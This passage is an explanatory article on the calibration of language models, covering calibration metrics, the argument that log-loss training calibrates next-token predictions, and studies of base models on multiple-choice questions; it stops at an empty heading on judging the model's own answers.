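# Token-level calibration from log loss and calibration about claims and actions in language models

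## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated?

A forecaster is calibrated when its probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it rains on about seventy of them. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, are also forecasters, because they assign probabilities to what text comes next. Those probabilities are often well calibrated, but the evidence is mixed on whether a model also gives calibrated probabilities that what it writes is true or that it will succeed at a task it is given.

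A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short strings of characters: a common word is often a single token, a rare one several. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the one that comes next. To produce text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. (At "temperature 1" the draw follows the model's probabilities exactly; lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens.)

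During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Its penalty at each token is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that occurred. A model with no other training is called a base model. It continues text, so it answers a question only insofar as an answer is a likely continuation. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which covers everything after pretraining: fine-tuning on example answers, optimising towards responses that raters prefer, and reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more probable. A finding about a base model may not hold for the assistant made from it, so it helps to check which of the two an experiment used.

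### Measuring calibration

The usual formal definition comes from work on image and document classifiers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, consider a model that picks an answer $\hat{Y}$ and attaches a confidence $\hat{P}$ to it. With $Y$ as the true answer, the model is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

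So of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right.

Researchers can't check this condition directly on a finite test set, because few predictions share exactly the same confidence. They therefore group predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compute the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin. Plotting accuracy against confidence gives a reliability diagram. A calibrated model's points lie along the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

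The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. With $n$ predictions in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where acc is the accuracy within the bin and conf its average confidence. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.9 and 48 of them are right, while the other 40 average 0.6 and 24 are right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The number depends somewhat on how one draws the bins. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, whereas Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study of models trained at Anthropic, put equal numbers of predictions in each.

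A second common measure, the Brier score, needs no bins. Glenn Brier proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. It also measures more than calibration. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard decomposition, in which the Brier score equals the average squared calibration error plus the variance in outcomes that remains once the forecast is known. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can therefore still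 have a Brier score well above zero, and a model with a better Brier score than another may be worse calibrated.

All of these measures need only a confidence and a mark of right or wrong for each answer, yet developers seldom report them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found calibration results in none. They present this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. Most evidence about the calibration of language models comes from separate research papers, often on smaller or older models.

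### Calibration without discrimination

A forecaster who answers a hundred quiz questions, gives each answer 70% confidence, and gets 70 right is perfectly calibrated. But the confidences don't help anyone decide which answers to double-check, because they are all the same.

This forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. Ties get half credit under the convention in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), so the forecaster who always says 70% scores 0.5, the same as guessing. A score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

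The table compares this forecaster with two others who give the same hundred answers.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on fifty answers (45 of them right), 50% on the other fifty (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| The same split, with the numbers halved to 45% and 25% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.74 |

Halving the confidences ruins the calibration but doesn't change the AUROC, which depends only on their order. This failure is comparatively easy to repair because a fixed rescaling restores the right numbers, but no rescaling will help the forecaster in the top row.

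How useful a confidence score is for filtering out errors depends on its discrimination. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published results on factual questions and found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. That share was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher. The exact figures depend on the distribution of confidences they assumed, but the simulation shows that a model whose reliability diagram is close to the diagonal can still make many undetected errors.

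### Calibrated on which cases?

Whether a model is calibrated can depend on which collection of cases it is judged on. Detommaso and colleagues give the example of a model that answers questions about US state capitals and also supplies citations for theorems in functional analysis. Suppose it assigns 80% confidence to every answer, and is right on 95% of the capitals and 65% of the citations. It is perfectly calibrated on an even mixture of the two, but overconfident on the citations alone. Their remedy, multicalibration, requires the probabilities to match the frequencies within many overlapping groups of questions at once. This is a stronger condition, but it only covers the groups somebody thought to include.

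Kadavath and colleagues ran into the same problem when they trained a 52-billion-parameter model to estimate, from a question alone, the probability that it would answer correctly, which they call P(IK), for "I know". For each training question, they sampled 30 answers at temperature 1 and used the fraction that were correct as the target. A version trained only on TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, was very well calibrated on new TriviaQA questions. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the missing last word of a passage, its estimates were uniformly low, and they call its calibration there "terrible". Its Brier score on LAMBADA was 0.431, worse than estimating 50% every time.

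On arithmetic, the same version had an AUROC of 0.928, higher than on trivia, but a Brier score of 0.194. When the researchers added arithmetic and other tasks to the training data, the AUROC rose only to 0.987, but the Brier score dropped to 0.042. The trivia-trained estimates had already put the arithmetic questions in nearly the right order, so most of the error was in the overall level of the estimates. The statement "the model is calibrated" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the distribution of questions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) defines calibration relative to a named distribution, such as TriviaQA or a set of school mathematics problems.

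### One question, many probabilities

The word "calibrated" is also ambiguous about which probability it refers to. Kadavath and colleagues' paper includes the question "Who was the third president of the United States?", whose answer is Thomas Jefferson. One can read at least seven probabilities off a language model in connection with this question, and an eighth if the model is acting on a task.

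| Kind of confidence | How one obtains it | The event it is a probability of |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probability | Read the probability of the token "Thomas" after the question | The text continues with "Thomas" |
| String probability | Multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in "Thomas Jefferson" | The text continues with exactly these words |
| Answer-letter probability | List lettered options, with Jefferson as B, and read the probability of "B" | The text continues with "B" |
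| Semantic confidence | Sample many answers, group them by meaning, take the share of the largest group | A fresh answer from the model will have that meaning |
| P(True) | Show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability of the token for "True" | The proposed answer is correct |
| P(IK) | Run a trained estimator on the question alone | The model's own sampled answer will be correct |
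| Stated confidence | Ask for a number and read what the model writes, such as "95%" | The answer that goes with the number is correct |
| Success estimate | Ask for the probability that a whole attempt at a task will work | The attempt ends in success |

String probability misleads most often. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, explain that the probabilities of a model like GPT-3 express uncertainty over ways of wording a claim. A model might put all its probability on answers that mean Jefferson but split it evenly among "Thomas Jefferson", "Jefferson", "It was Thomas Jefferson" and "The third president was Thomas Jefferson", so that each string has a probability of only 25%. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities, since the token probabilities are multiplied together. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a string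 probability of about 0.35. Researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 in this case. That makes long and short answers comparable, but the result is no longer the probability of any particular event.

Lettered options avoid the wording problem because each answer is represented by a single token. The letter's probability is still a prediction about text. To the extent that quizzes in this format come with correct answers, it can also be read as the probability that Jefferson is the right answer.

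Another way to avoid the wording problem is to sample several answers and add up those that mean the same thing. Kadavath and colleagues give an example prompt that lists five "brainstormed" answers to the question: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. If a model had produced these five, its semantic confidence in Jefferson would be 0.4. The prompt then proposes James Monroe and asks whether that is true, so P(True) should be close to zero. Going by the five samples, P(IK) should also be 0.4, but only because the most common answer is the right one. If the model had produced Monroe four times and Jefferson once, its semantic confidence would be 0.8, but P(IK) should be 0.2. Semantic confidence describes only the model's own output, so we have to compare it with the answer key to find out whether it also tracks the truth.

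Stated confidence is different in kind because it is text. The probability that a model writes "95%" need not be anywhere near 95%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that the written number is still what matters to most users, who see the text and not the probabilities underneath.

These measures can disagree sharply about the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open post-trained models on four question sets. They kept each model's answer and stated confidence fixed and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probabilities. The geometric mean of these probabilities averaged 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. The ranking of the answers also changed, with AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757, compared with 0.702 for stated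 confidence. Stated confidence therefore looked like a better guide to correctness than token probabilities measured after the bare question, but a worse one than those measured after the original prompt. The effect was weaker in the base versions of the models. Choices like this may well explain some of the conflicting findings in this literature.

The last row of the table concerns agents. An agent is a language model running in a loop in which a program carries out the actions the model writes, such as searches, file edits and commands, and feeds the results back to it. Suppose the owner of a history website asks an agent to correct the site's list of presidents. The model may assign 99% probability to Jefferson and still fail, because it edits the wrong file or breaks the page.

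*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) defines the success estimate as the probability that an agent built on a given model succeeds at a task, given the information available at that point. That information may be the task description alone, a half-finished attempt or a completed one. In the paper's experiment, models attempted 100 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, and a second agent built on the same model then estimated the probability that the finished work was successful. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but the model had solved only 35% of the tasks.

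In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) defines the target at every step as the probability that the episode ends in success, given everything that has happened so far. He argues that confidence in each single action has no clear meaning for long tasks, because many routes lead to the goal, so several actions may be acceptable at any step, and only the final outcome provides a definite label.

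### Text, truth and success

The eight kinds of confidence concern three kinds of outcome. Next-token, string and answer-letter probabilities are forecasts of text and are checked against the text that follows. P(True), P(IK) and stated confidence are about truth, as is semantic confidence once someone grades the most common answer. Checking them requires an answer key and a rule for applying it, such as exact match, equivalence of meaning or another language model's verdict. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) does not specify the rule in its definition, and notes that correctness itself can be ambiguous in open-ended conversation. Success estimates are about whether an agent will complete a task, and checking them requires letting the attempt finish and testing the result.

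A model could be calibrated about text but badly miscalibrated about truth if its training text repeats a popular mistake. It could also be calibrated about truth but assign inaccurate probabilities to its own success at a fifty-step task in an unfamiliar code base. Log loss in pretraining measures only how well a model predicts text, so any claim that calibration carries over from text to truth, or from truth to success, needs its own argument or experiment.

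## Why does training on log loss calibrate next-token predictions?

The case for calibration about text begins with the fact that log loss, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule. Take a single context, meaning all the tokens so far. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability that token $x$ comes next in the kind of text that makes up the training data, and let $q(x)$ be the model's probability for it. The model's expected loss then splits into two parts:

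$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\log q(x)] = \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{1}{p(x)}}_{H(p)} + \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The first part is the entropy of the true distribution. It measures how unpredictable the text is at this point, and it doesn't depend on the model. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $p$ to $q$, which is the extra loss due to the model's errors. Because $\log z \le z - 1$, with equality only at $z = 1$,

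$$-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \le \sum_x p(x)\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} - 1\right) \le 0.$$

So the KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $q = p$. The true probabilities therefore uniquely minimize the expected log loss.

Suppose a token has a true probability of 0.7, and we group all other tokens as "something else". The table gives the expected log loss, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), of four forecasts. For comparison, the last column shows a simpler penalty, which is one minus the probability given to whatever occurred.

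| Forecast | Expected log loss | Excess over the entropy | Expected simple penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.082 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0 | 0.420 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.154 | 0.340 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.778 | 0.304 |

When the true probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 has an expected log loss of 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 = 0.765 nats, which is the entropy of 0.611 plus a KL divergence of 0.154. The loss rises quickly with overconfidence because the log loss on a token has no upper limit as its forecast probability approaches zero. Under the simple penalty, the best forecast would be 1, so a model trained on it would learn to put all its probability on the most likely token.

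The log loss on a document is the sum of the losses at its tokens. A model that predicted the true next-token probabilities in every context would therefore have the lowest possible expected loss, and it would also be calibrated.

### Calibration far from the minimum

No trained model matches the true probabilities exactly, so this does not yet explain why trained models are calibrated. The true probabilities depend on everything that shapes human writing, including facts missing from the model's training data and computations it can't do. A real model has a limited number of parameters, and developers train it by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes many small parameter changes, each of which reduces the loss on one batch of text.

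Yet models are calibrated on text long before they are close to optimal. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested Pythia, a family of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. It compared each model's predicted token with the real one at a random position in each of 100,000 samples from held-out parts of that text collection. Every model had an ECE below 0.1, which is not a very demanding threshold, and the smallest and largest models differed only slightly. As the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained, its ECE fell early and then stayed low while accuracy kept rising.

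However, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that minimising a proper loss within a restricted family of models can produce a badly calibrated model, even if the family contains a perfectly calibrated one. Their example uses logistic regression, a simple statistical method. The user guide for scikit-learn, a widely used software library, describes it as well calibrated by default. In the example, half of the cases have label 0, with a measurement $x$ spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half have label 1, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 0% when $x$ is below −1, 50% when it is between −1 and 1, and 100% when it is above 1.

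Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to this data. The curve with the lowest log loss gives a probability of about 79% at $x = 0.9$, where 50% would be correct, and about 83% at $x = 1.1$, where the label is always 1. Logistic regression could also fit a flat curve that predicts 50% everywhere, which would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss.

### When no easy improvement is left

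Błasiok and colleagues show that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no post-processing function lowers its expected loss. A post-processing function revises each forecast using only the forecast itself, without looking at the case again. A mediocre model can meet this condition without reaching the global minimum of the loss.

If the model is calibrated, then among the cases with forecast $v$ the event happens with frequency $v$, and because log loss is proper, no other single forecast gives a lower average loss on those cases. If the model is miscalibrated, some of its forecasts don't match how often the event happens, and correcting them lowers the loss. For example, if the event happens only 70% of the time when the model gives it 90%, changing every 90% to 70% lowers the loss by an average of 0.154 nats on those cases. Neither argument requires the forecasts to be close to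 the true probabilities in individual contexts. Logistic regression can't make this correction because the revised forecasts no longer form an S-shaped curve, so it can't represent them.

A neural network can't represent every conceivable post-processing function either, and real models are at best approximately calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues therefore prove a version with some tolerance. They allow only gradual revisions, in which a forecast $v$ becomes $v + \eta(v)$ and the function $\eta$ is 1-Lipschitz: the changes made to any two forecasts differ by no more than the forecasts themselves do. For squared loss, with $f(x)$ as the forecast, $y$ as the outcome (0 or 1) and $K$ as the set of gradual revisions, the "post-processing gap" is the most that any such revision could save:

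$$\text{pGap}(f) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - f(x))^2\bigr] - \inf_{\kappa \in K}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - \kappa(f(x)))^2\bigr]$$

A model is locally loss-optimal in this sense when the gap is zero or nearly zero. This differs from a local minimum in the usual sense, where small changes to the parameters don't reduce the loss.

To measure calibration, they use the smooth calibration error,

$$\text{smCE}(f) = \sup_{\eta}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - f(x))\,\eta(f(x))\bigr],$$

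where $\eta$ ranges over 1-Lipschitz functions with values between −1 and 1. One can think of $\eta$ as a set of weights, one for each level of confidence, chosen to bring out any systematic difference between outcomes and forecasts. The smooth error is zero exactly when the model is perfectly calibrated.

The ECE would be awkward here because tiny changes in the forecasts can make it jump. Suppose a model forecasts 50% for every case, and the event happens in half of them. Its forecasts then shift to 51% for the cases where the event happens and 49% for the others. If there is a bin boundary at 50%, the ECE rises from 0 to 0.49, although the forecasts are slightly more informative than before. The smooth error rises only to about 0.005.

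The main theorem relates the two quantities for any model and any distribution of cases:

$$\text{smCE}(f)^2 \;\le\; \text{pGap}(f) \;\le\; 2\,\text{smCE}(f)$$

The first inequality implies that a model is close to calibrated if no gradual revision would improve it much. The second implies the converse, that gradual revisions can't much improve a model that is already close to calibrated. For example, if a model gives 0.9 on every case when the true frequency is 0.7, its smooth calibration error is 0.2. Revising 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the expected squared loss from 0.25 to 0.21, so the gap is 0.04, exactly the square of the calibration error.

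For log loss, the revisions apply to the logit, $\log\frac{v}{1-v}$, which is the number a network computes just before turning it into a probability. With both quantities redefined on logits (marked by a star), the theorem becomes

$$2\,\text{smCE}_*^2 \;\le\; \text{pGap}_* \;\le\; 4\,\text{smCE}_*,$$

and the ordinary smooth error is never larger than the starred one. Because of the square, this guarantee is looser than it may look. If revisions could still save 0.005 nats per prediction, the calibration error could be as high as 0.05, and at 0.02 nats it could be 0.1. So a model can be close to the best achievable loss and still be visibly miscalibrated.

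The theorem doesn't show that trained networks are locally loss-optimal, and the argument that they are is informal. A network can carry out a gradual revision with a few extra layers. If adding layers would noticeably reduce the loss on held-out data, the developers of a state-of-the-art model would presumably have added them. Błasiok and colleagues also conjecture that SGD on a deep enough network finds such improvements by itself.

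They do prove calibration for idealised training that minimises squared loss plus $\lambda$ times a measure of the model's complexity. If the model family includes every revised version of its members, and a revision adds at most 1 to the complexity, then the trained model has a smooth calibration error of at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$. But they don't prove that SGD on real networks works like this, and the theorem covers only yes-or-no outcomes. Nakkiran and colleagues later extended the equivalence to predictions over many classes, including classes of answers that share a meaning.

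*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves a related claim for recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformers behind current language models. It shows that minimising next-token loss is enough to make a model's output hard to tell apart from the training text over stretches of a given number of tokens. Any test that could tell them apart would point to a way of lowering the loss, so nobody has to build one. The proof uses the same style of reasoning as the calibration argument, but for longer pieces of text.

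### The argument with a single parameter

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a version simple enough to check by hand. They treat a base model as a probability distribution $q$ over whole texts, with $p$ as the distribution of the training text. Choose a threshold, and let $A$ be the set of texts whose probability under the model is above it. The miscalibration at this threshold is

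$$\delta = |q(A) - p(A)|,$$

the difference between how often the model's own output falls in $A$ and how often real text does.

Now multiply the model's probability for every text in $A$ by a factor $s$, and rescale everything so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. The expected log loss becomes

$$L(s) = L(1) - p(A)\log s + \log\bigl(s\,q(A) + 1 - q(A)\bigr).$$

The derivative of the loss at $s = 1$ is $q(A) - p(A)$, whose magnitude is $\delta$. If $\delta$ isn't zero, a small change of $s$ in the right direction reduces the loss. For example, with $q(A) = 0.9$ and $p(A) = 0.7$, the derivative is 0.2. The best value of $s$ is about 0.26, which lowers $q(A)$ to 0.7 and reduces the loss by 0.154 nats, the same amount as in the single-token case.

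Any family of models flexible enough to approximate this rescaling should therefore have a small $\delta$ once training reaches a local minimum. The argument also works for responses to prompts, with the same factor $s$ for every prompt. $\delta$ is easy to estimate by comparing the share of training texts that exceed the threshold with the share of model outputs that do.

But a small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration, as Kalai and colleagues note. $\delta$ measures error at a single threshold, whereas the ECE combines errors at all levels of confidence. Within $A$, probabilities that are too high can cancel out those that are too low. A model that assigned the same probability to every possible text would have $\delta = 0$ even if it had learned nothing about language. Kalai and colleagues need only this weak form, because $\delta$ is one term in their lower bound on the rate of factual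 errors in base models.

### Why image classifiers are often overconfident

The image classifiers that Guo and colleagues examined in 2017 were also trained on log loss but were poorly calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues attribute this to the difference between training loss and test loss. SGD makes a network locally optimal on its training data, but the network is calibrated on new cases only if it is locally optimal on them.

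Those classifiers went through a fairly small set of images many times, until they labelled all of them correctly. After that, the easiest way to reduce the training loss was to push every confidence towards 100%. The classifiers still made mistakes on new images, but now assigned nearly 100% confidence to those wrong labels too. If a two-class classifier is right on 90% of new images, raising its confidence on every image from 90% to 99% increases its test loss from 0.325 to 0.470 nats without changing any labels.

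Nakkiran and colleagues observe that people who train classifiers mostly care about the error rate, so they often keep training while the test loss rises. People who train language models monitor the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises.

The amount of data also matters. In a single pass through a huge corpus, nearly every batch is new to the model, so its training loss is effectively its loss on unseen text. Błasiok and colleagues expect image classifiers trained on massive datasets to be well calibrated for the same reason, and some recent ones are. But more data doesn't reliably improve calibration by itself. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), the size of the pretraining dataset had little consistent effect on an image classifier's calibration error, and longer pretraining increased the error slightly while improving accuracy. All of these classifiers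 were fine-tuned on a second dataset before the test, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

If the contrast comes from training practice, language models should start to look like the old classifiers when they see the same text too often, and their loss curves do. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained small models repeatedly on subsets of FineWeb, a collection of web text, with 10 to 100 million distinct tokens. The loss on held-out text reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. Larger models reached the turning point in fewer passes. Averaging the logits of several independently trained models reduced the later rise. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the held-out loss under standard training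 reached its minimum around pass 16 and then rose.

Accuracy can keep improving while the held-out loss rises. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) follows a standard language model with a billion parameters through 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens. After the held-out loss began to rise, the model assigned lower and lower probabilities to both the right and the wrong options of multiple-choice questions. But the probabilities of the wrong options fell more, so the model kept getting better at choosing the right one. A developer who used benchmark scores to decide when to stop would train well past the minimum of the held-out loss, which is what made image classifiers overconfident.

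This may soon matter, since Yang and colleagues expect the supply of text to replace computing power as the main limit on pretraining. The local argument suggests that calibration would get worse if developers kept training past the point of lowest loss. A rising loss alone wouldn't show that calibration had worsened, because log loss also rises when a model gets worse at telling likely tokens from unlikely ones.

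### What the guarantee covers

The argument strictly applies only to text from the distribution on which the model minimised its loss. Language models aren't pretrained on trivia questions alone, so to extend the argument to a trivia dataset, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that the pretraining text is so large and diverse that the model behaves as if it had trained on such questions. They also assume that the prompt resembles something in that text.

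They also sketch a condition for a model to be calibrated on several kinds of text at once. The model must be able to make the right adjustment for each kind and to easily recognise which kind it is reading. It can easily tell trivia from school mathematics, but calibration could fail on careful and careless web pages about the same medicine if the model can't tell them apart.

The guarantee also assumes that the context comes from the pretraining corpus, which is mostly human writing. Pretraining doesn't train the model to predict what follows its own mistakes. When the model generates text, its earlier output becomes part of the context, and the loss on human text doesn't directly limit how miscalibrated its later predictions can be.

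Even on human text, calibration only means that a model's probabilities are right on average. A model that ignored the context and gave every token its overall frequency in the language would be perfectly calibrated, just as a forecaster who always says 70% is calibrated if the event happens 70% of the time. Real language models have too low a loss to be that crude, but they could still be overconfident in one kind of context and underconfident in another, with the errors cancelling out in the average.

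Multicalibration rules out such cancellation between the groups it covers, and minimising loss can help achieve it too. Błasiok and colleagues cite a proof that minimising squared loss over sufficiently deep networks yields multicalibration with respect to smaller networks of a fixed complexity. The groups covered are roughly those that a small network could pick out.

How well this holds for a given model has to be tested. Zhu and colleagues found that calibration depended much more on model size when they tested only the first token of names and other entities in Wikipedia text than when they tested text in general. Training does the least to correct errors in rare cases. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 instead of the correct 0.7 on one token in a million, its average loss rises by about 0.00000015 nats, so training has almost no effect on the error, however much that token might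 matter to a user.

Finally, the argument covers only errors that a simple adjustment could remove. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that a base model's loss can't be lowered by any adjustment the model could easily learn through light fine-tuning. For the confidence in the most likely next token, the adjustment depends only on a probability the model has already computed, so the assumption is about as safe as it can be. They don't expect the entire distribution over a very large set of possibilities to be calibrated, because that would involve far too many adjustments to learn from samples.

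Suppose the training text includes many long integers, each followed by the word "prime" or "composite", and a model gives "prime" a probability of 70% every time. If only 60% of the numbers are prime, lowering that probability to 60% would reduce the loss, and training should lead to that change. If 70% are prime, the model is calibrated, even though the true probability for each number is either 0 or 100%. The model could then reduce its loss further only by getting better at distinguishing primes from composites.

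## Are base models calibrated when the answer is a single token?

Multiple-choice questions with lettered options are the easiest way to test whether a model that is calibrated about text is also calibrated about truth, because we can treat a letter's probability as both a forecast of the text and the probability that the option is right.

In the founding study of this kind, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, each pretrained on 850 billion tokens. The questions came from BIG-Bench (a large, varied collection of tasks), MMLU (exam-style questions in 57 subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages) and LogiQA (logic puzzles). In a typical prompt, the question was "Who was the first president of the United States?" and the options were (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson.

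The largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities on all four collections, including LogiQA, which was difficult for the models, and TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. It was usually good "zero-shot", when the prompt contained only the question, and better "few-shot", when the prompt began with several solved examples. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable relationship between accuracy and ECE across the BIG-Bench tasks, so a model could be well calibrated on tasks where most of its answers were wrong.

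### Why the options have to be visible

The format contributed a lot to this result. By default, BIG-Bench lists the options without letters, and the model has to write out the whole answer. Kadavath and colleagues found poorer calibration in that format, even though the model sees the same options. Lettered options avoid the problem of competing wordings because the model answers by choosing among a few tokens, one for each option.

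Showing the options also makes the question easier, because the model only has to compare them. Asked who the first US president was, it can choose Washington by ruling out Obama and Jackson, even if it couldn't name him without the options. A model can therefore be well calibrated on lettered questions but badly calibrated on the same questions without options.

The measured calibration error also depends on which options are counted. Kadavath and colleagues drew their calibration charts from the probabilities of all options, but computed the ECE from the most likely option only, which gives a larger number. Suppose a model always gives its top choice 70% and the other three options 10% each, and the top choice is right 60% of the time. The gap between probability and accuracy is then 0.1 for the top choice. The other options are each right about 13.3% of the time, so their gaps are about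 0.033. Averaging over all four options gives an ECE of 0.05, half the value for the top choice alone.

### Calibrated at chance level

Zhu and colleagues also gave MMLU questions to the Pythia models, with five solved examples in each prompt. All eight models scored only slightly above chance (25% with four options). Yet the ECE fell steadily as the models got larger, and their confidence moved into a lower and narrower range. The ECE also fell during the training of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, while accuracy barely improved. The ECE rose at the last checkpoint, which Zhu and colleagues think may be a sign of overfitting.

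They suggest that larger models may be more aware of their own limits. A simpler reading is that a model that can't answer the questions is calibrated if it gives every letter 25%, and that larger models come closer to doing this. That is better than guessing confidently, but it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues repeated the test on other model families. The ECE fell with size in LLaMA-2 and OPT, but not consistently in the original LLaMA models.

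### More recent base models

These results are now mostly of historical interest, since researchers have tested newer and much more capable base models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested two sizes each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 base models on MMLU. Each prompt contained one question with lettered answer options and no solved examples. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 81%, and ECE from 0.040 to 0.103.

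Judging by its values, this ECE seems to count only the top option, although the paper describes it as covering all four. Covering all four would make it look better than a figure computed the way Kadavath and colleagues did. The paper reports an ECE of 0.42 for the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, which is right on 58% of questions. At that accuracy, a model that was almost certain of its top choice every time would have an ECE of about 0.42 if only the top option counted, and about 0.21 if all four did.

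Base models from three developers are still fairly well calibrated on lettered questions. The benefit of size is less clear than it was in 2022. ECE fell slightly from the smaller to the larger model in the Llama pair (0.066 to 0.057) and the Qwen pair (0.043 to 0.040), but rose in the Gemma pair (0.062 to 0.103). Three pairs are too few to establish a trend, and none of these models is close to the strongest systems of 2026.

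### None of the above

Kadavath and colleagues wanted to know whether their models could judge an answer on its own merits, and not only relative to other answers. They replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". This option is correct when the answer it replaced was correct, and wrong otherwise. (The change spoils questions that have no unique right answer, but they considered it sensible for the vast majority of MMLU.)

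Accuracy dropped substantially, and calibration on "none of the above" became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and putting five or even twenty solved examples in the prompt didn't fix this. To choose it with the right frequency, a model has to recognise that the other three answers are all wrong, and the best of them may still look fairly good. Writers of ordinary quizzes may also seldom make "none of the above" the right answer, in which case a low probability would be a reasonable prediction of quiz text. But the solved examples should have corrected that expectation, and Kadavath and colleagues found it particularly surprising that they didn't.

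The models did better when asked about one answer at a time. The prompt proposed an answer, and P(True) was the model's probability that it was correct. The test used the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer to each question in the multiple-choice sets, so half of the proposed answers were correct. On BIG-Bench, the largest model was well calibrated over most of the range, but overconfident near 0 and 100%. Overconfidence near 100% is a problem because that is where people are most likely to skip checking an answer.

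### Judging the model's own answers

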